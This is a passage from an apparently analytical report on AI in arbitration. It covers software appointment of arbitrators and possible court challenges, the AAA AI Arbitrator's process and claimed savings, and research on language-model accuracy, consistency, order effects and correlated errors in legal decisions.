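In a lottery, the parties can know the whole rule beforehand, and the only explanation for any name is that it was drawn. A score implies that one candidate is better than another, and a losing party will want to know why. If the institution cannot explain the score, the party cannot rule out that it favoured the opponent.

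A fair draw will sometimes select a poor arbitrator, but it is no more likely to do so in cases that one side would otherwise win. A flawed score, however, can produce the same mistake in every case, perhaps in favour of companies that use the institution often. Outsiders can also test a draw by repeating it, but repeating an opaque score may show only that it gives the same answer each time.

A lottery is also harder to influence through small changes. As the earlier example of three candidates showed, a modest change in the weights can move someone from first place to last. If software automatically appoints the top scorer, whoever sets the weights can decide who the arbitrator is. If the score only decides which 20 people are qualified, and the institution then draws one of them at random, manipulating the score to get a favourite into the pool gives that person a 1 in 20 chance of being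 appointed.

Such a combination seems better than either method alone for parties who want no part in the choice. It would exclude people who know nothing about the subject, and the parties would need to trust the score much less. It would not correct for a roster that leans towards one side.

People accept lotteries only on certain conditions, as the disputes over FINRA's manual removals and Poland's secret program showed. A score which outsiders can test, with weights published and fixed before the case, could meet similar conditions, because the objection is to opacity rather than to the use of a machine.

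### When the losing party objects

Suppose the institution in the refrigeration case has a rule that its software will appoint the sole arbitrator. The software picks an arbitrator, who orders the distributor to pay €150,000. The distributor asks the court in Singapore to annul the award and later resists enforcement in Brazil, arguing both times that no human chose the arbitrator.

The courts would first look at what the parties had agreed. The model law leaves parties free to choose the method of appointment and does not require a person to carry it out. Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, which lets a court refuse enforcement because of how the tribunal was composed, also puts the parties' agreement first. If the contract adopted rules that plainly let software make the appointment, as the AI Arbitrator's rules do for the human who signs its awards, then the institution did what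 the parties had agreed, and the distributor would probably lose on this point.

The distributor would have a much better argument if the rules gave the appointment to the institution's president, but the president automatically approved whatever name the software produced. The distributor could then say that it had agreed to the president's judgement and never received it. If the president had read a shortlist and chosen from it, the software would only have assisted. Under the Convention, the distributor has to prove the facts, which might be hard without the institution's records. A court may also enforce an award despite a breach, so the Brazilian court could overlook one that made no real difference.

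Many institutions apply the rules in force when a case begins, even if the contract is older. A company that signed in 2019 might therefore be treated as having agreed to an appointment by software that the institution introduced in 2026. Courts generally accept routine updates to rules, but the distributor could argue that this change was too fundamental to be routine.

Even a procedure the parties have agreed on must treat them equally. In *Dutco* (1992), France's highest court held that the parties' equality in appointing arbitrators is a matter of public policy, which they cannot waive before a dispute arises. The claimant had named its own arbitrator, while two respondents with different interests had to share one. Some institutions can intervene earlier. Feng and Shen quote a rule of the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission that lets its chairman replace an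 agreed procedure that is "manifestly unfair or unjust".

An algorithm that picks one arbitrator for both sides appears to treat them equally, but the treatment would be visibly unequal if only the manufacturer could enter preferences or see the scores before signing the contract. A hidden bias towards frequent users would be harder to classify and to prove. To prove it, the distributor would need the algorithm's weights or records of many past appointments, and the institution might refuse to disclose either, claiming they are trade secrets.

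The distributor may also have objected too late. If the appointment letter said that software had made the choice, and the distributor went through the hearing without complaint, it would probably have waived the objection under the model law. If the letter gave only a name and the distributor learned of the software's role after the award, it would have a good answer to a claim of waiver, because it had not known of the breach. An institution therefore protects both the parties and its awards by disclosing its use of software at the start.

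A party can also challenge the arbitrator, which is a separate remedy with a narrower purpose. Under the model law's default procedure, the party has 15 days to bring the challenge after learning of the tribunal's formation or the relevant facts. It must show justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's independence or impartiality, or that the arbitrator lacks a qualification the parties agreed on. If the software picked someone who used to advise the manufacturer, the distributor's challenge should succeed. The challenge should fail if the distributor's only complaint is that the software's reasoning is secret, because that secrecy is not evidence against the arbitrator.

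Rules written for human appointments may also fail to cover new problems. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Neutrality*, Indian law treats several appointments by the same lawyers within three years as a possible ground for challenge. If software assigned the same arbitrator to ten of the manufacturer's cases, no lawyers would have made those appointments. The arbitrator would owe the manufacturer nothing for them, but might have become dependent on the institution.

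No court appears to have ruled on whether software can validly appoint an arbitrator under the Convention or the model law. The closest cases, *Leggett* and *Rowicz*, concern random draws, not scores that rank candidates on merit. Courts have therefore not settled whether adopting an institution's rules is enough consent to such a score, whether a secret score can satisfy equal treatment, or whether an official's signature matters if the official never considered another name.

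## How an AI system prepares an award for a human arbitrator

Software can also do much of the tribunal's work. On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) opened its AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human arbitrator to sign. At first, it was available only for two-party construction disputes without a hearing. *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, describes the eligible cases as low in value, with no complex questions of fact or law.

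The American Arbitration Association has described the software's role in different ways. Under Rule 2 of its current rules, the parties consent to have the software "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The association's product page calls the software mainly an analytical and summarising tool that does not decide cases on its own. Diana Didia, the association's chief information and innovation officer, describes it in terms closer to the rules. In the association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, she says it differs from tools that only summarise documents because it analyses the law and proposes outcomes.

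### A dispute over extra work

Suppose a drywall subcontractor in Ohio claims $22,000 from a general contractor for extra work. Their contract allows payment for extras only with a signed change order. The site manager ordered this work by text message, but the contractor had twice paid for extras the manager ordered that way. The contractor replies that nobody signed an order and that some of the work was defective.

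Both sides must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, even if their contract already names the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The subcontractor files on the AAA's online platform, accepts its terms and pays $2,500. The contractor then has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration and the subcontractor gets the fee back. The original rules could be read as starting the timetable once the respondent missed the deadline, even without its agreement. The February 2026 version starts the timetable only after the respondent has agreed. After that agreement, the case continues even if the contractor files nothing more.

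The subcontractor then files arguments, evidence and legal authorities, followed by the contractor and then the subcontractor again, with ten business days for each filing. Software sends most of the messages they receive during this process. It also extracts each side's claims, writes short descriptions of the exhibits, prepares the conflict checklist and selects the human arbitrator. Software has already organised the file the arbitrator receives, but accounts differ on when she joins. According to the National Law Review, she joins before the software summarises the whole case, while according to Mondaq, she joins after the parties have commented on the summary.

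The parties and the arbitrator can change different parts of the software's work:

| What the software produces | What the parties can do | What the arbitrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of claims, descriptions of exhibits and authorities | Correct their own | Read them |
| Summary of the whole case, with key issues and a timeline | Comment on it | Read it with the comments |
| Summaries of the key issues for the arbitrator | Nothing | Edit them |
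| Analysis of each issue | Nothing; they never see it | Give feedback |
| Draft award | Nothing; they never see it | Approve, edit or rewrite it |

The list of issues probably influences the result most. Suppose the software identifies two issues, whether there was a signed change order and whether the work was defective, but misses a third, whether the contractor gave up its right to insist on a signature by paying for the earlier extras. The draft will cite the right clause and may analyze the first issue correctly, but the subcontractor will lose a claim it might have won.

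The subcontractor has two chances to prevent this. If the software describes the text messages as "messages about scheduling", the subcontractor can correct the description. It can also comment that the case summary leaves out an issue, but the arbitrator decides whether to act on the comment. A small business without a lawyer may not notice that anything is missing.

The arbitrator can add the issue before the software begins its legal analysis. Her judgement may matter most at this stage, because one added line changes everything the software writes afterwards. If she adds the issue after the software has drafted the award, she has to rework a text that already looks finished.

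The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". They can check the software's understanding of the case before the award is issued. This is an advantage over ordinary arbitration, where a party may learn that the arbitrator misread an exhibit only when the award arrives. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) notes that parties often feel their judge or arbitrator did not understand the evidence. However, the parties cannot check the software's reasoning. Ordinary arbitrators do not usually show the parties their drafts either, but they sign reasoning they worked out themselves.

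### The arbitrator's five days

The draft contains brief reasons and a proposed result, which can include damages, legal fees and a division of the costs. It also cites the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The arbitrator can use the citations to find the change-order clause and check that the draft quotes it correctly. Evidence the draft overlooked is harder to find, because the citations only cover the evidence it relies on. To discover the two earlier payments, she would have to read exhibits that the draft doesn't mention.

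The award is due just five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, and the association may extend that only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances". In that time, the arbitrator has to read the comments, settle the issues, respond to the analysis and review the draft.

The fee also limits how much the arbitrator can realistically read. The $2,500 covers both the association's administrative costs and the arbitrator's pay, and the rules do not specify her share. If she charged $400 an hour, the whole amount would pay for just over six hours, even if the association kept nothing. That might be enough for a thin file, but probably not for a dispute with several hundred pages of invoices and site reports.

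The rules require the arbitrator to be diligent and describe her as the person who will "hear and decide the case". Yet the rule on awards requires her only to review the draft and does not require her to read the exhibits. She may consider only what the parties submitted and has no express power to ask for a missing invoice.

The platform's terms, in the American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), let the arbitrator "accept, modify, or disregard" anything the software produces. They also state that its output may be incorrect, incomplete, outdated or biased, and that the association does not monitor it in real time. The arbitrator is therefore the main safeguard against a mistake in the reasoning in any particular case. The February 2026 rules added "revising as needed" to the description of her role, but the original rules already let her rewrite any part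 of the draft.

After the arbitrator signs the award, either party has ten business days to ask her to correct a clerical or arithmetical error, but she cannot reconsider the result. The parties also agree not to call her or the association's staff as witnesses in court, so a subcontractor who suspects that nobody read the text messages will find it hard to prove.

### How the association built it

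The association says it trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. According to McKinsey, whose AI division QuantumBlack helped build the system, lawyers and other specialists annotated more than a thousand past cases, marking the arguments, evidence and decisions. It says QuantumBlack also worked with arbitrators to learn how they break down a claim and assess evidence, and turned their methods into prompts and agents. An agent here is a program that gives a language model one part of the job, such as listing the claims, and passes the result on. In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, then its chief executive, described the product's name as shorthand for "a series of agents".

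Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models, so "trained" does not mean that the developers built a language model from scratch. The 1,500 awards would be far too few for that. Akin writes that the developers "fine-tuned" the tool with the labelled examples, which may mean that they adjusted a model or only that they improved its instructions.

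Didia also mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a defined collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before it writes. In the drywall case, a search might retrieve the change-order clause and the text messages. If it misses the records of the earlier payments, the model's draft may not account for them.

The old awards are useful examples, but some of the 1,500 are probably wrong, because courts do not correct arbitrators' mistakes about facts or law. A system that imitated the awards perfectly would repeat their errors. Omer Er warns in Mealey's International Arbitration Report that such a system could entrench old biases and suppress legal arguments missing from the training awards. Gorer (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Arbitration* about awards that consistently favour certain contract clauses. If the arbitrators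 in the old cases nearly always enforced signed-order clauses strictly, the system might give little weight to the subcontractor's argument about the earlier payments. Outsiders cannot easily check for this, because the awards are confidential and the association chose them.

Future versions of the system may learn partly from its own output. The terms permit the association to use anonymised data and feedback to train its private version of the model, but not the underlying foundation model. The wording of the box that users tick is broader and mentions their submissions and the AI's output. If awards that began as AI drafts enter the training data, an error that arbitrators repeatedly miss could look like settled practice.

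### What the reported savings measure

The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time for commercial and construction cases. These figures seem to come from tests, not from a year of real disputes. On its question-and-answer page of October 13, 2025, three weeks before the launch, the association already claimed savings of 20–25% in time and "35% or greater" in cost, and attributed them to "early testing". In December 2026, its product page listed the same two figures for construction disputes as "early results".

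Akin reports that the association projects a typical case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50% and about twice the advertised saving. The timetable in the rules is longer than that. If both sides use all their time, the response, the three submissions and the award take up to 45 business days, or about nine weeks, not counting the stage for comments. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early or the count starts later.

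The parties have 40 of those 45 business days, so faster drafting cannot shorten the case much. Most of any time saved must come from tight deadlines and the absence of a hearing, and an institution could impose both on an arbitrator who used no AI. A fair test would compare the AI Arbitrator with a human working to the same timetable. It is also unclear from the product page whether the cost saving includes the parties' legal fees, which are often higher than the arbitrator's.

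Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath of the law firm McDermott Will & Emery point out in Mealey's that the process may be no cheaper than an ordinary arbitration if the arbitrator analyses the evidence independently. If she relies on the software's analysis instead, she is more likely to miss its errors. The reported savings are hard to judge without knowing how many hours the arbitrators spent on each case.

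### The missing figures

It is unclear how many cases the AI Arbitrator has handled. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) mentions a "first official case" by March 2026, but this is a weak source, written with the help of AI. The product page in December 2026 did not report the number of cases, how often arbitrators change a draft or reverse its result, or how often the drafts contain errors. In February, Akin was still waiting for more reliable data on the quality of the awards.

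The association probably has some of this information. Didia says that the system's performance is scored continuously and that problems go to the responsible teams, but she gives no scores. She says that systems need to be validated again when the underlying model changes. The association should also be able to count the changes to the drafts easily, because the same platform handles both the draft and the signed award.

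Suppose arbitrators signed 200 AI-drafted awards after changing the wording in 120, the amount in 20 and the winner in four. The 2% reversal rate could mean that the drafts were nearly always right or that the arbitrators seldom reviewed them closely enough to disagree.

To find out which, the association could give a sample of the files to other arbitrators who had not seen the drafts. If they chose a different winner from the draft in 12% of cases, the 2% reversal rate would look suspiciously low. But human arbitrators also disagree with one another, so two of them should decide each case separately. If their decisions differed in 12% of cases too, the drafts would differ from an arbitrator's decision no more often than another arbitrator's decision would. Even then, the 2% rate would be far below 12%, which would suggest that the drafts had influenced the arbitrators who signed the awards.

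The association would have to report such figures separately for each version of the software. By December 2026 the software had reached release 1.6, and a result from the version launched in 2025 may not apply to that release.

### Other disputes and the Resolution Simulator

In May 2026, the National Law Review described the service as handling construction claims of up to $25,000. By December, the service also accepted commercial cases argued on documents alone. Its rules set no maximum claim. The commercial version needs its own tests, because commercial disputes range from unpaid invoices to software licences, and 1,500 construction awards are much less help with licence disputes.

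In May, the association planned to expand next into disputes between health insurers and the providers they pay, which are numerous and often involve small amounts. It has also talked about cases with more than two parties, cross-border disputes and "cultural nuances". The refrigeration dispute between the Danish manufacturer and the Brazilian distributor belongs to a later phase because it is cross-border.

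Gorer worries about a two-tier system, in which large claims get extensive human deliberation and small ones get an AI-driven procedure. The risk is real, but someone with a $22,000 claim may otherwise get no arbitration, because traditional arbitration would cost too much. The AI Arbitrator's fee is about 11% of that claim. The fee would be half of a $5,000 claim, so the system is still too expensive for many small disputes.

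The association announced the Resolution Simulator, its single-party tool, in March 2026. Because no opponent takes part, the simulated decision is only as reliable as the user's account of the other side's case. If the contractor leaves out the two earlier payments, it will probably get an encouraging result and may turn down a sensible settlement.

The American Arbitration Association built the simulator on the AI Arbitrator's reasoning, so a lawyer can also use it to rehearse, rewording a submission until the simulated result improves and then filing that version in the real case. Dechert recommends that parties do trial runs and use clear headings and short position statements so that the software can process their submissions easily.

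Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of the law firm Reed Smith had predicted in Mealey's that parties would build "shadow" models of the AI Arbitrator to test their arguments, and that those with the best tools might gain an advantage. By offering a simulator to everyone, the association reduces the need for private copies. But a contractor with fifty disputes a year has far more chance to learn from repeated use which arguments work than a subcontractor with one dispute.

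### Similar systems

The Canadian service aiADR, offered by ADR Chambers, also handles small claims. ADR Chambers charges a fixed fee and promises a result in less than two months. It says it familiarised the system with Canadian case law and taught it "how not to hallucinate", meaning not to invent facts or sources, but its announcement contains no test results.

The human arbitrator becomes involved only after aiADR has reached a decision, so she would have to notice that the finished award omitted the issue of the earlier payments. The AAA's process is better designed in this respect because the arbitrator can correct the list of issues first.

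Arbitrus.ai is a start-up service that promises binding decisions without a human arbitrator. Before its launch in February 2025, its developers tested it on 100 hypothetical cases and reported no hallucinations and complete coverage of the issues, according to LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025). This result is encouraging but does not rule out a modest error rate. If the system hallucinated in 3% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing no hallucinations in 100 cases.

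Hypothetical cases are also likely to be tidier than a real contractor's file. The claim of complete coverage depends on who listed the issues for each case. If the developers did, the test could not detect issues they had overlooked, and in a real case no arbitrator would be there to add them.

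## How accurately and consistently AI systems decide cases

The AI Arbitrator's product page gives no error rates, so the best evidence on how well AI decides cases comes from experiments with general-purpose language models.

Accuracy in those experiments is hard to measure when competent lawyers disagree about a case, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Mistakes are easy to see in a simple case, such as an unpaid invoice that the buyer admits owing. But in the drywall dispute, two good arbitrators could disagree about whether the general contractor gave up its right to a signed change order by paying twice without one, and neither would have made an obvious mistake.

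Researchers have to use substitutes for a right answer, mainly these four:

| Yardstick | What researchers check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human judges | Whether the model reaches the same result as people who decided the case | The people may be wrong or divided |
| Legal correctness | Whether the result follows from the law | The law may allow more than one answer |
| Consistency | Whether the same file gets the same result when the model runs again | A model can be consistently wrong |
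| Indifference to irrelevant facts | Whether the result changes when only something like the order of the arguments changes | People disagree about what is irrelevant |

A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a program that always ruled for the respondent would be perfectly consistent and unaffected by irrelevant facts, but it would also ignore all the relevant ones.

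### Closer to the rules than judges are

In an early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal came from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). GPT-4o received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

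Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The opposite was true of the judges, while law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

GPT-4o therefore did badly on agreement with human judges and well on legal correctness. It also did well on indifference to irrelevant facts, if a defendant's character is irrelevant to the appeal. However, the 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, with only about eight per version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on judges.

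In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment on deciding which state's law governed a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is a strong result on a technical question, but it depends on treating departures from the rule as errors. A judge who departs from a flexible legal standard may be using discretion that the law allows.

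Posner doubts that such strictness is a virtue. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The objection is weaker in arbitration because the model law lets arbitrators decide by their sense of fairness instead of the law only if the parties expressly authorise it. Many companies also choose a governing law because they want predictable results.

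Even strict contract law contains terms such as "reasonable", which require judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often within the human range, but their answers varied much less than people's. An arbitrator who asks a model whether three days' notice of a defect was reasonable may get a sensible answer with no sign that people disagree about it.

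### A contract with a missing term

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested contract interpretation against a known answer. They took real agreements, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. The term typically covered what would happen if some event occurred. For contracts, this method addresses the objection by critics of AI in legal interpretation that no experiment can show whether a model reads a text correctly, because nobody knows the correct reading.

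Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers recovered 59% of the terms, and the models recovered 88%. The models also did well on a larger set of 119 contracts.

These results are encouraging for disputes over incomplete contracts. But the models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. That was still better than any human group, but a party that had bargained for unusual protection would face a much higher risk of error than one with a standard deal. The experiment also used terms the parties had agreed on. In a real dispute, there may be no agreed term to recover because the parties never settled on one.

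Older models did much worse when they had to write a whole decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models up to GPT-4.1 on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40%. The best answers could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, so a polished draft is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

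### The same question, asked twenty times

A model that has low confidence in an answer may give a different one when run again on the same file. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 US appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a separate model to condense each case into five paragraphs and change the names. They then asked three models, now several generations old, which side should win. Each model answered every question 20 times, at the settings expected to produce the least variation.

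| Model | Questions on which its answers conflicted | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column somewhat overstates the problem, because a question counts as unstable even if 19 of the 20 answers were the same. The figures in the last column are close to what a coin toss would give, but the judges had also disagreed on these cases.

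A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. An arbitrator who reviews a single AI draft may therefore find nothing wrong with its reasoning and never learn that another run would have favoured the other side. An institution could run the system 20 times and tell her how the results split between the parties, for example 14 to 6.

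### Order, wording and advocacy

Newer models are fairly stable when the case file stays the same, but how a case is presented can still affect the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases that had split appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups using the same or other models decided who should win.

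The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The result changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14–17% for GPT-5.1 and 16–18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed in 58% of trials for GPT-5-nano, a small model, at its lowest reasoning setting.

Some of these changes would have happened even if the arguments had stayed in the same order. Without any arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 92% of the time at its higher reasoning setting. Two runs of such a model could disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so random variation may explain its 11% disagreement rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time at its higher setting. Random variation would then account for a disagreement rate of at most 6%, well below the 18% observed, so the order of the arguments probably affected its answers.

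The quality of the advocacy also affected the outcomes. The four advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each should have won about half its cases if only the merits counted. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model decided the cases. When the large commercial models decided, the range was about 66% to 79%.

Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case changed these advantages only slightly, which suggests that much of the advantage came from presentation rather than from better arguments, which should persuade a judge. A party with a better lawyer or better drafting software might therefore gain an edge before an AI adjudicator. The same might happen before a human adjudicator, so this result alone does not show that the model is worse.

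A model that is little affected by the quality of the advocates is not necessarily a good judge. GPT-5-nano at its lowest setting was among the least affected, probably because it was often close to guessing.

The order of the evidence can have a similar effect. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate guilt from 1 to 10. Each model produced 720 ratings under the basic instructions. Both rated the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, although the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

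Better instructions did not eliminate the order effect. Asking the models to reason carefully reduced it by about a third of a point in GPT-4o but did not reduce it in GPT-5.2. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by 0.39 points. A more reliable safeguard might be to run each case in both orders and alert the arbitrator if the results differ.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models answered inconsistently when asked different versions of the same question about the ordinary meaning of legal language. In an arbitration, whoever writes the list of issues also writes the questions for the model, so an arbitrator should check the list for loaded wording as well as missing issues.

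### Ninety-nine disputes and three models

The most relevant test for small claims used real disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers over unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some disputes to Kleros, an online service in which randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. Three people who run or oversee Kleros described the test in a Wolters Kluwer blog post.

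AI models received 99 of these cases, with the same files and decision rules as the human jurors. The models had to rule for either the customer or the company.

| Model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 must have disagreed on between 11 and 17 cases, depending on how many customers won under both. The post reports that Opus 4.7 was closer to the human jurors, but does not give the jurors' totals.

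The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 of the 99 cases (89%). That rate looks high because the company won most cases under either version. Ten of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7 lost under Opus 4.8, while only one customer went from losing to winning. If the differences were random, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 85 tests.

The models' written reasons suggest why their rulings differed. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

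Neither approach is absurd, and the test does not show which was legally correct. The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Kleros sells decisions by human jurors. But anyone with the files could check their main finding, that a routine software update changed who won.

### Choosing the model

The Kleros paper argues that choosing a model will replace choosing an arbitrator. A company that knows which model tends to favour it has a reason to name that model in its standard contract. It could cheaply test several models on its old disputes, while a customer with one $60 claim has no such files and little reason to try. Brokerage firms have a similar advantage when they strike names from a list of arbitrators, but naming a model in a standard contract could affect every future case.

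Models can differ much more than they did in the Lemon cases. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner) reports on 158,388 answers from five models about whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side would receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. All five models correctly calculated when breaking the contract would be profitable, so the disagreement was apparently about values.

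Rizner, who works for a legal software company, asked the models for advice, not a ruling, and a model that advises against breaking a contract might still award the usual damages when deciding a case. The models' advice did depend heavily on their instructions. Telling them to act as the client's attorney raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach by 24 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21 points.

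Parties could agree on a model in advance. Arbel and Hoffman call this a "Choice of Model" clause, and Rizner suggests naming a "model of record". Such a clause would have to specify the version and the instructions as well as the model's name. It would also need a fallback, because the provider may withdraw the version. Google retired one of the models in Suttle and Lillis's main experiment before they ran their test of argument order, so they had to use its successor.

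The Kleros paper proposes borrowing other safeguards from arbitration, such as lists of approved models, disclosure of the version used, and a right to challenge a model with a known leaning. An institution could make these lists more useful by publishing each model's results on a common set of old cases. Customers would then learn about its leanings without paying for their own tests.

### How consistent are people?

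Human decision-makers also disagree, but it is hard to measure how much because two arbitrators rarely decide the same case. The study of securities disputes described earlier found large differences between arbitrators, but it had to estimate them from separate cases.

Experiments allow a more direct comparison between AI systems and people. In the Polish criminal cases, the order of the evidence also influenced the human participants, who included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, but Bessis and colleagues found that the effect was markedly smaller in GPT-5.2. This result and Posner's choice-of-law experiment suggest that good recent models are more consistent than judges on some short, well-defined problems.

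Blair-Stanek and Van Durme selected appeals in which the judges disagreed, so their results are not a fair basis for comparing agreement among models with agreement among judges. The models agreed with one another in 70–79% of answers, while only one of the three possible pairs of judges agrees when a panel divides two to one. A fair comparison would also include the many appeals that the judges decided unanimously.

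More agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three people and three models as graders of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. When they graded how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.09 among the people and 0.41 among the models, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The models seem to have shared their own standard, but the people agreed so little that their consensus was not a reliable standard either.

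Posner would still leave close cases to people. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said in his lecture that he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could dispute the result. His argument is about who should answer for a decision that could go either way, so it would hold even if the human were no more accurate than the machine.

### When every case has the same error

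Suppose 1,000 customers bring claims that all depend on who must prove that a payment was unauthorised. If 200 arbitrators decide five cases each, and each arbitrator has an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding the rule, about 20 will get it wrong. That makes about 100 wrong awards, and the total will usually be between 60 and 140.

Now suppose one model decides all 1,000 cases, and there is also a 10% chance that it misapplies the rule in every one. The expected number of wrong awards is still 100, but there is a 90% chance of no wrong awards and a 10% chance of 1,000.

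In practice, arbitrators may share mistakes because they read the same textbooks, and a model may get a rule wrong in only some cases. The example still shows why an average error rate is not enough. If the model's mistake favours companies, every customer loses, and companies can rely on the mistake when they write their contracts. Courts will usually not correct it.

A shared error is, however, easier to find and fix. An institution that discovers the mistake can correct the system for all future cases, whereas it might never identify the 20 mistaken arbitrators. But the institution has to be looking for the mistake, and awards already issued would probably stand.

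### Would a panel of models help?

The Kleros paper suggests using several models, perhaps dozens, so that their leanings average out. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

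*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to make similar errors on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes they were worth is

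k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, a tribunal of three would be worth about 1.7. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another set of questions, the best member clearly beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7%.

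People's errors also overlap, but less. The corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three main sets of questions. None of these questions came from legal disputes, so the exact numbers may not carry over to arbitration.

A panel can still smooth out differences specific to one model, including much of the variation between runs. But a majority vote of the three models would have given Lemon's customers between four and seven wins, compared with 14 under Opus 4.7, the closer match to the human jurors in the original comparison. Four customers won under both versions of Claude, and ChatGPT could have supplied a second vote for at most three more.

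### Disputes outside the tests

The experiments cover appeals on a written record, small consumer claims, gaps in contracts and simplified criminal cases. Most used short texts in which someone had already picked out the important facts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions averaged 665 words, and the longest had 963. Longer questions made Gemini 1.5 slightly less stable but had no clear effect on the other two models. These results are little help in predicting how a model would handle the four thousand pages of maintenance logs in the refrigeration dispute.

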